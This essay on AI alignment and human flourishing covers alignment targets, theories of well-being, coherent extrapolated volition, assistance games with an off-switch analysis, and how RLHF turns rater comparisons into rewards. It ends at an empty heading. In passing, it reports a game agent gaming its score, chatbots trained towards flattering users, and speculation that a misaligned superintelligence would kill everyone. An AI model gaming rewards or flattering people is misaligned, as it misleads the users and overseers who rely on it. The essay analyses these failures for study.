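# Would AI aligned with human values help humanity flourish, and does that depend on deliberate design?

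## What it means to align AI with human values

AI alignment means making an artificial intelligence system act on a chosen target, such as its user's instructions, people's preferences or human values. The worry behind it dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Much of the research since then is about how to get a system to adopt a target and stick to it.

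Even if that research succeeds, two questions remain. Would an AI that had learned human values, meaning what people consider worth caring about, bring about the good lives those values describe? And does a good outcome require people to choose institutions that promote it, or could it happen without anyone aiming for it?

Whether AI aligned with human values would help humanity flourish and whether flourishing depends on deliberate design are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. An AI that had really learned human values might make lives go well, but companies might build something else, because customers pay for something else, until a law requires them to change. In that case human values would be enough, but somebody would still have to choose to build AI that has them. Alternatively, human values might not be enough, because today's moral views have a large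 gap that nobody has noticed, and the world might still turn out well by luck.

### The targets of alignment

Suppose a man who lives alone and has work at eight asks a chatbot at eleven at night to keep talking to him until morning. How an "aligned" chatbot responds depends on what it is aligned with, and people have used the word to mean different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) says AI could be aligned with instructions, intentions, two kinds of preferences, interests or values.

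Suppose a man who wants company asks a chatbot to talk with him until morning. A chatbot that follows his instructions literally will keep producing text after he falls asleep. Such literalism is a real engineering problem. Gabriel cites a system that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A chatbot that follows the man's intentions does better, because it works out that he wants company and stops when he falls asleep. But intentions can be misinformed or harmful, as the man's intention to stay up all night may be.

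Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows. If the man has answered every message until three in the morning for a month, the chatbot infers that he likes this and keeps going, and tomorrow it might start the conversation itself. The inference is shaky because the same behaviour fits many goals. He may want company, be unable to sleep, or be putting off the next day. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper objection is that nobody has shown why revealed preferences should have authority at all. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they care much less about the future than the present. Some of their preferences are about how other people should live, and some are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who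 have known little but deprivation come to expect no more, and a man who has been lonely for years may similarly ask for a chatbot because he has stopped hoping for human company.

One fix is to serve his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he were rational and knew the relevant facts, including how he will feel at eight. A chatbot that does this may well say goodnight at midnight. But it can no longer learn its goal just from what he does, because somebody has to specify how to correct his actual preferences. The correction also guarantees little. On David Hume's view of reason, full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, so a perfectly informed man could still prefer to talk until dawn.

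Interests are what is objectively best for him. A chatbot aligned with his interests attends to his sleep and, over the following weeks, to whether he sees other people. Gabriel thinks that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. He treats "do not act against human interests" as a rough boundary on acceptable AI, but interests are not a complete target. Stealing may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to steal, and appealing to interests does not by itself determine whose interests count or how to weigh one person's against another's.

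The last target on the list is values, which means the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. A society may care about the man's freedom to spend his nights as he likes, his loneliness, and the colleague who depends on him in the morning. A chatbot that weighed all of these might talk for a while, tell him plainly that he would do better to sleep, and let him decide. Gabriel favours a target of this kind because moral principles can combine the other targets, leaving people free to direct the AI within limits that protect everyone else. The principles can also include animals, future generations and the natural world. He says it remains difficult to settle which principles to pick and who has the right to pick them.

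A chatbot that ends the conversation for the man's own good could be accused of paternalism. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI that actively supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm. In *Positive Alignment*, they argue that whether such guidance is paternalistic depends on who authorised it. If the man had earlier asked for help keeping regular hours, the chatbot is holding him to his own longer-term goal. If the company decided on his behalf that he ought to sleep, it is imposing its goal on him, even if the chatbot says exactly the same thing.

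A coarser division has three targets: task preferences, human values and idealised values. Task preferences are people's judgements of how well a system did a particular job. Commercial developers have strong reasons to train on them, because customers pay for tasks and the data are easy to collect. A rater can say which of two poems is better, but nobody can compare two finished societies to judge which is more just. In the lonely man's case, raters judge the reply without seeing how he is the next morning. This training therefore favours whatever reply they rate highly, probably a warm one, which may include a line about getting some rest because that reads well.

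Idealised values are those people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer. The best-known proposal for basing AI on them is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004. These values may differ greatly from people's present opinions. Many people in medieval Europe would have rejected homosexuality, including some who would have accepted it after longer reflection. It is also unclear how people would view friendship with a chatbot after long reflection. An AI that acted on idealised values might talk with a user until dawn or might refuse, and the user could not easily check whether it had correctly judged what they would want on reflection.

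Gabriel doubts that the choice among these targets can be cleanly separated from the engineering and left until later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which fits a morality of maximising total happiness more easily than one of rights that nobody may trade away. Part of his argument is dated, since he wrote in 2020 that understanding what a reason is was well beyond most artificial agents, and chatbots now discuss reasons fluently. But his concern about optimisation still seems relevant, because a system that discusses rights fluently may not reliably respect them under pressure to maximise something else.

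### What counts as a good life

An AI that serves people's interests needs some account of what those interests are. Theories of well-being are usually divided into three families, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Derek Parfit gave the three their standard wording in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes that wording but argues for a broader classification.

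Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. In a well-known objection, you must choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, whose faint pleasures can last as long as you like. By Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough, but many people say they would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are higher in quality, though critics suspect that this relies on a value other than pleasure. The weightier objection is the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people would not plug themselves in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. An endlessly agreeable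 chatbot raises a milder doubt about whether pleasant experiences are enough for a good life, though it is far from being such a machine.

Desire-fulfilment theories hold that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On this view, satisfying the man's wish to talk tonight may not be best for him if it conflicts with his wishes to keep his job and to have friends. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Part of the dispute about AI and preferences is this older dispute about what is good for people. Someone who accepts a desire theory will think that an AI serving well-informed preferences has more or less served the person, while someone who accepts an objective-list theory will think it could satisfy every preference and leave the person badly off.

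All three theories concern what is good *for* a person, which is narrower than what people value. In the encyclopedia's example, giving money to a development charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. People also value justice, and many value wilderness and the welfare of animals. An AI could therefore serve human values faithfully and still leave some people slightly worse off for the sake of these other things.

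"Flourishing" means a life going well as a whole. *On the promotion of human flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2017) proposed a way to measure it without first settling the philosophy. VanderWeele named five domains: happiness and life satisfaction; mental and physical health; meaning and purpose; character and virtue; and close social relationships. A domain qualifies if people generally regard it as an end in itself and nearly everyone wants it. He added financial and material stability as a sixth item for flourishing over time because, although money is only a means, losing it endangers the other five. He argued that life satisfaction alone is not enough, because a person may feel satisfied while being utterly depraved, lacking meaningful relationships, or depending wholly on narcotics. He did not claim that the list is complete, and expected religious people to add communion with God.

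The largest attempt to measure these domains is *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the same people over several years. Its first wave had 202,898 participants in 22 countries. The study's index uses twelve questions, two for each of the six items, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89; the United States averaged 7.11. Many rich countries did well on financial security and on how people rated their lives, but less well on meaning, relationships and helping others. The researchers warn against ranking countries by these averages, because people in different cultures interpret the questions and use the scale differently, and they do not claim that wealth reduces meaning. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about expecting AI to improve lives mainly by making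 societies richer.

Every answer in the index is a self-report, a weakness that bears directly on AI. The character domain measures how far people agree with statements such as "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", and the relationships domain measures how content they are with their relationships. A depraved but self-satisfied person, VanderWeele's own example, could score well on both, and so could a man who had come to find a chatbot's company sufficient. The index also leaves out the condition of a person's community, although the researchers' definition of flourishing includes it. It is still a much better measure than satisfaction with a single conversation, but it cannot settle a dispute between desire theories and objective lists, because it mostly records how people judge their own lives.

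Repeated measurement helps researchers tell whether something changed people's lives or merely attracted people whose lives were already different. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the second wave of the study, which by then included mainland China. The study retained 62.0% of its participants, ranging from 23.5% in Hong Kong to 90.5% in mainland China. Losses on that scale matter most for before-and-after comparisons, because people who drop out may differ from those who stay in ways that statistical weighting does not fully correct.

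### Luck, by-product and design

The man at the keyboard could get a good night's sleep by luck, as a by-product or by design. It would be luck if the chatbot's servers failed at midnight and he gave up and went to bed. It would be a by-product if the company charged a flat monthly fee, so that every extra hour of conversation cost it money, and made the chatbot wind conversations down early to save on computing. He and thousands of others would then sleep better every night, though nobody at the company had thought about their sleep. A by-product in this sense is a good result that a mechanism reliably produces although nobody aims at it. It would be design if the company, a regulator or the man himself, through his settings, decided that the chatbot should help people sleep and set it up to do so.

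If the man sleeps well tonight because a server failed, he has no reason to expect the same tomorrow. If he sleeps well as a by-product of the company charging a flat fee, that lasts only as long as the fee does. Should the company switch to advertising, which brings in more money the longer people stay, the same pursuit of profit would keep him awake. When the system is designed to let him sleep, someone is responsible for noticing and correcting failures, though that person may also be wrong about what he needs.

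A good result is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Großmann (2026) makes a related point about harm in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that an aligned system may do damage by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. We therefore have to know the mechanism behind a result. The market is the obvious candidate, but people disagree about what it would produce. *Alignment is not all you need* rejects the claim that the market will solve the social problems AI brings, arguing that an efficient market would speed up the replacement of human workers and the concentration of power.

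People can also design an institution for the sake of its by-products. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a firm, a market, a court or a legislature. Legislators who write competition law, for example, want low prices, although no seller in the market does. So "nobody designed it" may mean that nobody chose the outcome, or that nobody chose even the rules that led to it. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, which is much stronger.

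People hold five views on these two questions. Some think an AI with the right human values would be enough, since it would work out for itself what else a good future needs. Others object that AI systems in practice learn preferences, which are rankings of options without the reasons behind them, and that satisfying preferences is not the same as making lives go well. A third group worries that even an AI that faithfully served human values could lead to a comfortable future that misses most of the good that was possible. A fourth group puts institutions first, arguing that what matters is whether AI serves only its operators or everyone it affects, and that firms, markets and states decide this. A fifth group expects good outcomes to arise as by-products of trade or competition, for example, without anyone designing them.

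## The view that an AI with the right human values would be enough

People often fail to get what they value because they do not know how to get it. Nearly everyone would like a cure for dementia, but nobody has found one. People who hold the first view expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any person at nearly every intellectual task, to remove this limit. Those tasks include medicine and engineering, but also working out which laws would reduce poverty or how two countries could settle a border dispute. What happens after someone switches on such a system depends mostly on its goals. If it is trying to achieve what people value, the other things a good future needs should follow. For example, if good lives turned out to depend on better courts, an AI that cared about good lives would discover this and help people build them.

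*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against this view but describes it as common among people who expect superintelligent AI. People who hold it think that either humanity fails to align AI and permanently loses its power, or it succeeds and can use AI to solve every other problem.

The argument extends to morality. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold point out that humans do poorly by their own standards. People find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, and a powerful enough AI that did the same would be dangerous. Price and Vold therefore argue that AI should be better than people ethically as well as intellectually. They think its intelligence would make it better than people at finding ways to a much better world, if there are any. For example, an AI might allocate a health system's resources more fairly and efficiently than people can.

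They also see two problems. First, people have to tell the AI what to look for, but they are confused about their ideals and disagree about them. Second, if people succeed, they may lose some autonomy to a machine that keeps them from behaving badly. In the hospital example, senior doctors would lose some discretion. Any serious version of the view needs an answer to both.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

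Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to say what an AI should look for without deciding in advance what is good. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B does not help Fred by giving him box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his "volition", which is what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions, including what a superintelligent AI should do.

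The process starts with everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. The programmers get the same say as anyone else. Animals and future generations get no say, so they count only as far as living people would care about them. The AI would build a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of their brain, and use it to predict what they would want under better conditions.

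Yudkowsky describes four improvements in those conditions. One is that people know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. Another is that they think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think for another week, see a much simpler way, and prefer it.

People would also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that he believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although he currently wants it.

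Finally, the AI's prediction assumes that people had grown up further together. What people come to believe depends on whom they talk to, so what they would think after years alone would be a poor guide. The AI has to predict how people would influence one another, and it may leave out influences they would not want, such as the most appealing trash television. Before using one of Fred's desires, the AI also checks whether he would want that desire to count.

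Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky names three measures of how far to trust them. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much a person contradicts himself, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to see the point of some other conclusions, and he might never understand others.

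People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a wish to count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also made it easier to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Where people's wishes depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. If people's wishes as a whole become too chaotic to predict, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down.

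Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days, and left both versions in the essay. He decided that detailed rules about agreement should probably not be built in at the start, because a rule requiring compromise is hard to remove by compromise. Instead, he thought the process should be a starting point that first determines what people would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all.

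Yudkowsky's answer to the worry about autonomy is that if people's extrapolated wishes include not having an AI act on them, the AI should replace itself or shut down. He also guessed that people would prefer a few background rules that everyone could learn to an AI that optimised every detail of their lives. He says that when one human advises another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. But he did not apply this rule to the AI. If a genie warned a man that his wish would kill him, then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him. So the AI may sometimes overrule people for reasons they have not accepted, and they would have to trust that it had predicted their wishes correctly.

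### Why he did not want a list

Yudkowsky objected to the much simpler approach of writing down what is good and telling the AI to pursue it, because whoever wrote the list might be wrong. He thought that moral views had improved greatly over the past few thousand years and would probably keep improving. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some practice that seems normal today may horrify later generations. An AI built around a fixed list would keep enforcing the mistakes in it. He also denied that the programmers had any right to make moral decisions for everyone else.

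He also had a more technical objection. A moral rule works between humans because they share a great deal of psychology that is not stated in the rule. A person told to keep children safe knows that this does not mean locking them indoors until they are eighteen, but an AI might not know this, or might not care.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point by treating human values as a sum of 245 components, U1(x) + U2(x) + ... + U245(x), where x is a state of the world. Ten commandments might give the AI rough copies of the first ten. It would make some mistakes because the copies are inexact, and it would ignore the other 235 components. It might then protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He admitted that human psychology does not work like this sum, but he thought the difference would only add to the mismatch between the AI's values and human values.

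This is an early form of the argument that human value is fragile, meaning that omitting one component can ruin the result. An AI that is maximising something else will sacrifice liberty whenever doing so gets it slightly more of what it is maximising, whereas an AI that merely knew nothing about liberty might leave people about as free as they are now. Yudkowsky's best-known example, from 2009, is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

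How much people lose depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between safety and liberty, and the total value to people is √s + √l, where s and l are the amounts spent on each. An AI that counts only safety spends all 100 units on it and achieves a value of 10. An even split would have achieved about 14, so people lose about 29% of the possible value. If the value is instead √s × √l, neither good is worth anything without the other, and the AI achieves 0 when an even split would have achieved 50.

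| How the two goods combine | All 100 units on safety | Even split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added: √s + √l | 10 | about 14 | about 29% |
| Multiplied: √s × √l | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The boredom example is closer to the case where the components are multiplied, because a wonderful experience loses most of its value if there is never anything else. If the components are added, the total can also be very bad when the omitted one can fall far below zero, as suffering can. So it is plausible that omitting some components would ruin everything, but too strong to claim that omitting any single one would. Nobody can say with confidence which components would have that effect.

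Part of the argument is also out of date. Chatbots now learn from vast amounts of human writing and can explain that people get bored or want to be free, so an AI built today is unlikely to lack information about one of the components. It could still give a value no weight if training rewarded it for something else.

### What Soares expected

Nate Soares quantified the view in 2022, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sorted possible futures by how good they would be. The best kind, "strong utopia", realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. "Weak utopia" realises less than 95%, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations in which people lead much better lives than today.

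Soares put the chance of strong utopia at 100%, after rounding, if people solve all the problems of aiming superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want. If they instead deploy a superintelligence without that aim, he thought there was about a 90% chance that the universe would end up with little or no conscious experience. He expected such an AI to kill everyone and use the available matter for something worthless.

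He also considered a world in which people never build superintelligence. His odds imply about a 3% chance of strong utopia in that world, partly because he thought it 80% likely that aliens, or an AI built by aliens, would eventually take over from a humanity that had no superintelligence to defend itself. If humanity were left alone, his odds imply about a 14% chance of strong utopia and a 68% chance of weak utopia. His guesses about aliens therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 3% and 100%. But weak utopia is also very good, so he thought that people without superintelligence would probably create a wonderful future if nobody stopped them.

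Even so, Soares thought that people would lose most of what was possible if they gave up superintelligence. Humans can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, while a superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts. The question of what the future should look like is subtle, and he expected people to answer it better with a superintelligence's help. Like Yudkowsky, he did not want to preserve today's values forever. He hoped that people's values would mature, and he thought an aligned AI might set up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to humans.

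Soares described his figures as rough and unstable, and he did not derive them from a model. They are useful mainly for showing how sharply he separates aligned from misaligned superintelligence. His top category, strong utopia, sets a much higher bar than most people have in mind when they ask whether AI would make lives go well. A future could fall short of it and still give everyone a better life than anyone has today.

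### Learning what people want by helping them

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, avoids the fixed list in a different way. He wants to build AI that tries to give people what they want while being uncertain what that is. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues set out the idea formally as a game between a person and an AI, now usually called an assistance game.

Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the person's action, b is the AI's action, and θ represents what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ. The AI starts with a probability for each possible θ, revises those probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses the action with the highest average reward, weighted by those probabilities. The person has a reason to teach the AI because both gain when it learns.

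Take the lonely man who asks a chatbot to talk to him until morning. The chatbot can either keep talking or help him get to sleep. He values one of these at 10 and the other at 0, and the chatbot is 60% sure that he would rather talk. If it acts on its best guess, he gets an average value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks him first, and the interruption lowers the value by 1, he gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. A chatbot that was 95% sure should act on its guess, because he would then get 9.5 on average. With these numbers, asking is better only when the chatbot is less than 90% sure.

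The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to let people stop it. Suppose it is considering an action that is 60% likely to be worth 10 to a person and 40% likely to be worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average. If the AI announces its plan and lets the person switch it off, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, which raises the average to 6. An AI that was certain it knew best would expect no gain from the switch.

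These results assume that the man answers correctly. If he is right only 80% of the time, asking yields 8 − 1 = 7, which is still better than 6. At 70%, asking yields 6, and the chatbot gains nothing by it. A tired and unhappy man at eleven at night may well be right less than 70% of the time about what he will be glad of later.

Being uncertain about θ helps only if the true θ is among the possibilities the AI considers. Suppose ringing his sister would be worth 10 to him, while talking to the chatbot and going to sleep are both worth nothing. If the chatbot asks him to choose between talking and sleeping, it has the downside of asking and gains nothing from his answer. This is the fragility problem again, because an AI that has left out boredom cannot discover it by asking about everything else.

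Russell's assistance game gives people a continuing say, but the AI has to rely on their behaviour to learn what they care about. Yudkowsky's extrapolation can correct mistakes that people do not know they are making, but nobody can easily check the corrections. Yudkowsky also never said how to program the process, and he warned that the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. An assistance game is at least precise enough for researchers to solve small examples.

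### Whether the claim is true by definition

One reader of Soares's estimates objected to his 100%, saying that he was in effect asking how likely a good outcome was, given a machine that creates good outcomes. If a good future is whatever people would ideally want, then an AI that successfully pursues everything people would ideally want will produce a good future by definition. Another reader replied that most people would agree about this case and that including it gave a baseline for the others.

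The reply is partly fair, but the claim is not completely empty, because it assumes that intelligence is what people lack. An AI with perfect values could still fail if someone else controlled the resources it needed, or if people had done something irreversible before it arrived. Soares assumes that a superintelligence could overcome most such obstacles, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

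But the definition hides much of the difficulty. "All of the problems involved in aiming" a superintelligence include finding out what people would ideally want, deciding whose ideals count, and dealing with any remaining disagreements. Someone who thinks good institutions are necessary could add those to the list. The claim would still be true, but it would no longer imply that values are enough and institutions are unimportant.

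Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this problem because it is a procedure, and a procedure can produce bad results. Even if an AI carried out Yudkowsky's instructions perfectly, people's extrapolated wishes might conflict, as those who doubt that moral reflection converges expect, or they might agree on something terrible. The claim that an AI following this procedure would be enough for a good future is therefore informative but much harder to defend, and giving it a probability that rounds to 100% would be far too confident.

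A defender can therefore make the view hard to refute by defining success as a good outcome, or make it informative by naming a procedure. The first version is little help to someone deciding what to build, who needs to know which procedure leads to the good outcome. Yudkowsky's strongest point in favour of his procedure is that it includes ways to notice and correct mistakes, which a fixed list of values does not.

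### Whether anyone would build it

Even if an AI with idealised human values would be enough, companies might build something else. In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning. In the ambitious kind, an AI learns what people want in the long run, including in situations that nobody has met before. In the narrow kind, it learns their short-term goals and how they pursue them. A narrow system could learn that the lonely man wants company tonight and a quiet alarm at seven, while an ambitious one would have to learn what kind of life he would want in a society where most people had artificial companions. The argument that an AI with human values would be enough depends entirely on ambitious learning, but most practical work is on the narrow kind.

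The commercial reasons for this are the same as those for training on task preferences. The firms that buy AI mostly want it to help them cut costs and increase sales. If a firm's profits come partly from pollution or from lobbying against a good law, an AI that does the firm's tasks well will also help it pollute or lobby.

An AI trained on tasks also wouldn't automatically become good at pursuing human values when someone asked it to. Language models have done well for years on tests of recognising common moral judgements, but knowing how to make a society more just requires much more than that, and would take separate, expensive training. A company that paid for this training would have less to spend on the abilities its customers want.

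Defenders of the view can answer that they claim only that the right values would be enough, which leaves open whether anyone will install them. A vaccine may be enough to prevent a disease even if no company finds it profitable to make. This is a good defence of the claim, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because people who hear that aligned AI will bring a good future usually assume this means the AI that companies are actually building. Those companies also use "aligned" for systems that do what their users ask.

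More hopefully, AI built for tasks could help people build AI with the right values, by helping researchers study how to specify values and helping everyone else think about what they want. Customers also pay for some moral competence, since a chatbot that insulted people or helped criminals would be bad for business. But the same AI could help companies make more persuasive advertisements, and that work pays better. The incentives probably favour some concern for human values, up to the point where customers or regulators stop noticing improvements. Going further would require additional funding or rules.

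Soares has a different plan for getting from one kind of AI to the other. He would start with an easier alignment problem, which is to aim a powerful AI at the limited task of preventing others from building dangerous AI. Humanity would then have as long as it needed to solve the harder problem of aiming AI at open-ended goals. This plan relies on someone acquiring the power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI and using it only for that purpose, rather than on the market choosing the right target.

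### Choosing the target

This view still requires deliberate design. A superintelligence with the right values would design whatever else people needed, but someone has to design the superintelligence first. *alignment to evil* argues that the motives of the organisation that builds it matter. A superintelligence could hit any narrow target, so an organisation that had solved the rest of the alignment problem could choose which one. If it was not committed to the common good, it would probably choose what its own members liked, and everyone else would lose out.

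Yudkowsky tried to reduce this power by referring as many questions as possible back to humanity. The programmers still have to decide whose minds the AI should model, how to extrapolate their wishes and what counts as agreement. He hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would correct any mistakes in these choices, but he was not sure they would. Different reasonable starting points might all lead to much the same result, or they might lead to different results that each seem right by their own standards. For example, an AI that started with the wishes of a single country might, after reflection, decide to include everyone else, or decide that it had been right to leave them out.

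On this view, success therefore depends on a great deal of deliberate design, nearly all of it done before the AI takes over the work. Other views spread the effort over courts, markets and legislatures, which people can repair one at a time. A mistake in a superintelligence's goals would affect everything it did, and people might not be able to correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky's provisions for the AI to rewrite its own goals or shut down are meant to address this, but they would also have to work from the start.

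The fragility of value makes design even more important. If only a tiny fraction of possible futures are good, an AI is unlikely to reach one by luck. A market that rewards a rough approximation of human values is unlikely to produce one either, because the approximation may leave out something essential. Soares thinks that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would, by default, lead to a wasteland.

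He could be wrong about current methods. An AI that learns from billions of pages of human writing might pick up most of what people care about, including things nobody thought to specify. Much of the target could then be a by-product of training, though the people who train the AI would still decide what to reward it for.

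## The view that satisfying learned preferences is not the same as flourishing

Nobody knows how to train an AI on humanity's idealised values, so companies use people's opinions of particular answers, which are far easier to collect. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot the first chapter of her novel and asks if it is ready to send to literary agents. The chatbot could tell her the chapter is wonderful, or that the opening drags and she should rewrite it first. To find out which answer is better, a company shows both to raters and asks them to pick. People who hold the second view doubt that an AI trained on such choices will make lives go well, because what people pick is often a poor guide to what they care about.

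### How comparisons become a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. The company first uses a large set of comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The first stage needs an assumption about how raters' choices relate to the scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, which is that people choose noisily. The probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's value to that person and β is how consistent the person is. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the better option. With two answers whose rewards are rA and rB, and with β set to 1, this becomes

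P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who wrote about paired comparisons in 1952. Rearranging it gives the difference in reward between two answers from the raters' choices: rA - rB = ln(P / (1 - P)). If 70% of raters pick the flattering answer about the novel, its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90% pick it, the gap is about 2.2, and if they split evenly, it is zero.

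In the second stage, a chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would flatter every would-be novelist, even though three in ten raters preferred the frank answer. Companies usually limit how far this stage can move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour, which makes the result less extreme, but the training still favours flattery.

The figure of 0.85 doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. Some may have thought that a beginner needs encouragement. Others may have skipped the chapter and not known that the opening dragged. The reward is the same either way, but the reasons matter when the situation changes. Someone who thinks beginners need encouragement would still want a chatbot to be frank with a woman who has found a lump in her breast. Raters would probably prefer frankness about the lump, and the reward model can learn that from more comparisons. But nobody can collect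 comparisons for every situation, so the chatbot has to generalise to the rest without the raters' reasons.

The comparisons do not even show that people choose what they like. Suppose raters tend to pick the answer they value less, so that β is -1, and they value the frank answer more by 0.85. The formula again predicts that 70% will pick the flattering one. The data fit both explanations equally well, so we reject this one because of what we already know about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem either.

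The data may also be poor. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes many preference datasets for consisting largely of nonsensical conversations, in which raters choose the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. This complaint is less serious than the one about missing reasons, because a company could fix the problem by writing better examples.

### What a ranking leaves out

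Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it marks one option as better without describing what makes it better. "Thick" concepts, such as kindness, honesty and health, describe something as well as praising it. On their account, someone deciding how to answer the novelist first judges each answer by several thick concepts and weighs these against each other. The frank answer is more honest, and the flattering one is kinder tonight, though perhaps not by next year. The person forms a preference only after this weighing, and a comparison records only that preference.

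Sometimes people cannot decide which of two options is better. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, but that does not make her indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred pounds on one side would settle the matter. A reward is a single number, so one option must score higher than the other or both must score the same. If people in her position split evenly, the formula gives both countries the same reward, just as it would for two identical tins of soup. An AI that maximises the reward might then steer her towards one country because of some trivial difference.

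Preferences also reflect more than people's values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that choices also reflect impulse, habit, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, and a preference ranking does not separate these from values. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships may be ambitious or may fear what other people will think, but the ranking is the same. A social media company can therefore keep a user scrolling until two in the morning and claim to be giving him what he wants.

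Their other objection is that people hold values for reasons, which a preference ranking leaves out. A man might run before work so that he will still be healthy when his children are grown. An AI given only his preference for running over staying in bed might fill his weekends with races, leaving him less time with his children. Disagreements between groups also become harder to resolve. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. Each side can answer the other's reasons, and one of them may change its mind. If an AI is given only the two rankings, the dispute looks like a difference in taste, and the AI can do little except count how many people are on each side. Rankings alone also make the abolition of slavery look like a change in taste.

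Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object less to current training than their title suggests. They accept training AI with rewards for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade price against quality. They also point out that raters seldom express their own preferences. Companies ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, so the raters are applying standards for an assistant's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose doing this openly. People would agree on standards for each role an AI has, and companies would train general chatbots to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it may have misjudged what someone wants, help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

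This improves the question companies ask raters, but the companies still have to rely on the raters' answers. A rater asked which reply is more helpful to the novelist may well pick the flattering one.

### Whether informed preferences would be enough

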